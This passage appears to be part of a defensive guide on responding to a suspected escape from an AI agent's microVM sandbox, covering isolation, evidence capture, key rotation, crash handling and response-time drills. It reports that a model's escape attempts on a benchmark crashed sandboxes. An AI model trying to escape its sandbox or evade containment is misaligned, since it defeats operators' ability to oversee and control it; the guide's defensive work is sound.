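3. The supervisor pauses the microVM from outside and saves a copy of its memory and disk for investigators.
4. The supervisor destroys the microVM and deletes the job's output folder. It keeps the original inputs and the log.
5. The operator replaces every key that the job could use, in this case the one for the exchange-rate service.
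6. The harness starts a new microVM from the original image and runs the acceptance tests in it.

The supervisor has to cut off network access first, since an escaped program could send more data while a large memory image is being saved. The supervisor should never rely on the worker to shut itself down, because escaped code could prevent the shutdown. The saved image may contain order data and hostile code, so it needs encryption and should run only on an isolated machine.

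A crash should start the same procedure. In all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox had stopped responding, and Marchand and colleagues attribute such crashes to the models' attempts to escape. A harness that automatically restarts a crashed sandbox would give the model another attempt and might delete the evidence of the first. Most crashes will not come from escape attempts, so the harness could start a new sandbox for other jobs while it holds the crashed one for review.

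The operator should time how long the drill takes from the alarm until the program stops, and separately until a person responds. The harness may stop the program in two seconds, but if the alert arrives at 10 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., a stolen key could remain usable for ten hours. One drill at night would reveal this delay. If nobody is on call, the supervisor needs permission to disable the key on its own.

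Finally, the operator should search for the marker file in the new microVM, the output folders and any machines waiting for their next job. If the file turns up anywhere except in the investigators' copy, the procedure restarted the old sandbox or copied part of it, and an attacker's files could have survived the same way.
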